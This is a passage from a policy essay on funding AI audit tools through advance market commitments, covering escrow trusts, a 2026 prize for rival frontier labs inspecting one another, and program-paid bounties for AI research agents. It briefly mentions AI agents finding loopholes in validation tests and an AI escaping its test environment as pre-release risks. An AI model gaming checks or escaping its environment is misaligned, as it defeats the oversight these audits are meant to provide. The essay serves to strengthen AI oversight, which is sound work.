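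The term sheet fixes a price but doesn't guarantee sales, a weakness it shares with the vaccine scheme. In this example, a sole entrant needs to expect to sell at least 706 audits to cover its costs. Before launching, the funder could ask buyers to sign orders for about that many, which would become binding only when a tool qualifies. If they won't sign, the funder has learned at little cost that there isn't enough demand.

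The commitment should let a developer's own tool compete for sales to other developers, since it may be the best one available. Rivals will hesitate to give a competitor access to their models, so an independent auditor should run the tool. The tool's developer would receive part of the payment but never see a rival's model or results.

### Why suppliers might not believe the promise

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on the risks of AI. Seven weeks later FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, and the contest ended with no prizes paid. Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest covered much the same questions, with far smaller prizes.

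A company developing an audit tool would risk $30 million, where an essay writer might have lost a few weeks' work, so the company needs much better protection than an announcement. Delaney's advice to use a reputable institution with little risk of bankruptcy is a good start, but suppliers are still exposed if the funder keeps control of the money.

The funder should irrevocably transfer the full $100 million to a separate trust before the scheme opens. A trustee, such as a large bank, would hold the money in escrow and pay it out only when the adjudicators certify that the contract's conditions have been met, regardless of the funder's instructions. Any supplier that registers should become a party to the contract, with the right to sue the trust for payment. The contract should also specify which law applies and which courts would hear disputes, because the funder, supplier and buyer may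 be in three different countries.

A trustee should also check the source of a gift before accepting it. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that had received donations from FTX, agreed to return about $27 million to the bankrupt company's estate. The trustee should insist on cash rather than shares. If a donor gives $100 million of shares in an AI company and their price halves, the fund can pay for only 625 audits, and the fall is likely to come when AI developers are cutting their own spending.

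These protections prevent the funder from using the money for anything else for up to six years, even if a better opportunity turns up. The funder could keep some flexibility by locking up $60 million for the first 750 audits and adding the remaining $40 million when a tool qualifies. But suppliers would give the later $40 million less weight, and if they ignored it completely, a sole entrant could expect only $32 million, barely enough to cover its costs.

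### The offer to pay for inspections by rival labs

In October 2026 the non-profit SFC offered between $5 million and $20 million to get frontier AI developers to help inspect one another. 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reports that the money is for non-governmental organisations and covers dangers that arise before a model's release, such as an AI escaping from its test environment or somebody stealing it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, will give at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other funders, up to $5 million more. If others give $10 million, the total reaches $20 million.

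Each inspection involves three parties. An independent organisation with expertise in auditing AI starts and leads the inspection on behalf of the public. A rival developer works as its contractor, supplying experts, computing power and AI models. The third party is the developer under inspection, which must agree to take part. If two developers inspect each other, each of the two inspections needs its own set of these three roles.

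Few people outside frontier developers know how such a company secures its models, and an independent auditor can't easily match the developers' computing power. The arrangement deals sensibly with this shortage, which the term sheet doesn't address. It also has a precedent. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for joint safety tests, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. But this doesn't show that developers would agree to the new inspections, because testing a rival's model is less intrusive than looking for weaknesses in the rival's security.

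A rival that assists the independent supervisor may also be biased. It could exaggerate faults to delay a competitor, or go easy on a company that will soon inspect it. The supervisor is supposed to prevent both, but may depend on the rival's staff to explain their findings. Tallinn also has a possible conflict of interest. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) describes Tallinn as an investor in Anthropic, which could be either the inspector or the inspected company. Tallinn has also called for a moratorium on developing frontier models, which an investor who put profit first would be unlikely to want, but the supervisors should still pair the companies without Tallinn's involvement.

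SFC's offer resembles a prize more than an AMC, because it has no price per inspection and no tail price. If each inspection costs $1 million, the offer would pay for five to 20. It could be a useful step towards an AMC, since the first few inspections would show what one costs, which faults it finds and whether developers will agree to a second. SFC could strengthen the incentive by withholding part of the payment until the supervisor confirms that the developer has fixed the serious faults.

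### Commitments that a program pays out

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose "computable" AMCs for AI agents that do scientific research. A funder would put money into a smart contract, a program that pays automatically when set conditions are met. In their example, an AI agent finds a new way to treat a neglected tropical disease, and the contract pays once somebody validates the discovery. The proposal hasn't been tried.

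Automatic payment would make the commitment more credible, because the funder couldn't refuse to pay after an agent had done the work. Agents could also check that the money was there before spending anything on research. But a program can't observe what happens in a laboratory, so it has to rely on a person or machine to report that the treatment worked, and that report can be falsified. Tomašev and colleagues call this the oracle problem, and suggest using scientific instruments that digitally sign each measurement.

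A sealed computer could similarly sign a record showing that an audit tool had examined a particular model. In the Google pilot, however, Google's own services signed and verified the record, so an outsider still had to trust Google. Even a perfect signature would prove only that the audit took place, not that the tool had checked for the right faults.

The proposal also omits the buyer. Tomašev and colleagues describe their computable commitments as programmable bounties, which pay for a validated discovery whether or not anyone wants to use it. Without a buyer's copayment, the scheme depends entirely on the validation, and they warn that AI agents are prone to finding loopholes in this kind of test.

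Another of their ideas would fit the audit term sheet better. They suggest withholding some of a discoverer's earnings until an independent laboratory, chosen at random to make collusion harder, has repeated the result. The audit fund could withhold $20,000 of each $80,000 subsidy for 90 days while a second team repeats one audit in 20. If that team found a serious fault that the supplier should have caught, the supplier would lose the money withheld for all its recent audits. A program could handle the payments, but only after three of the five adjudicators had signed.
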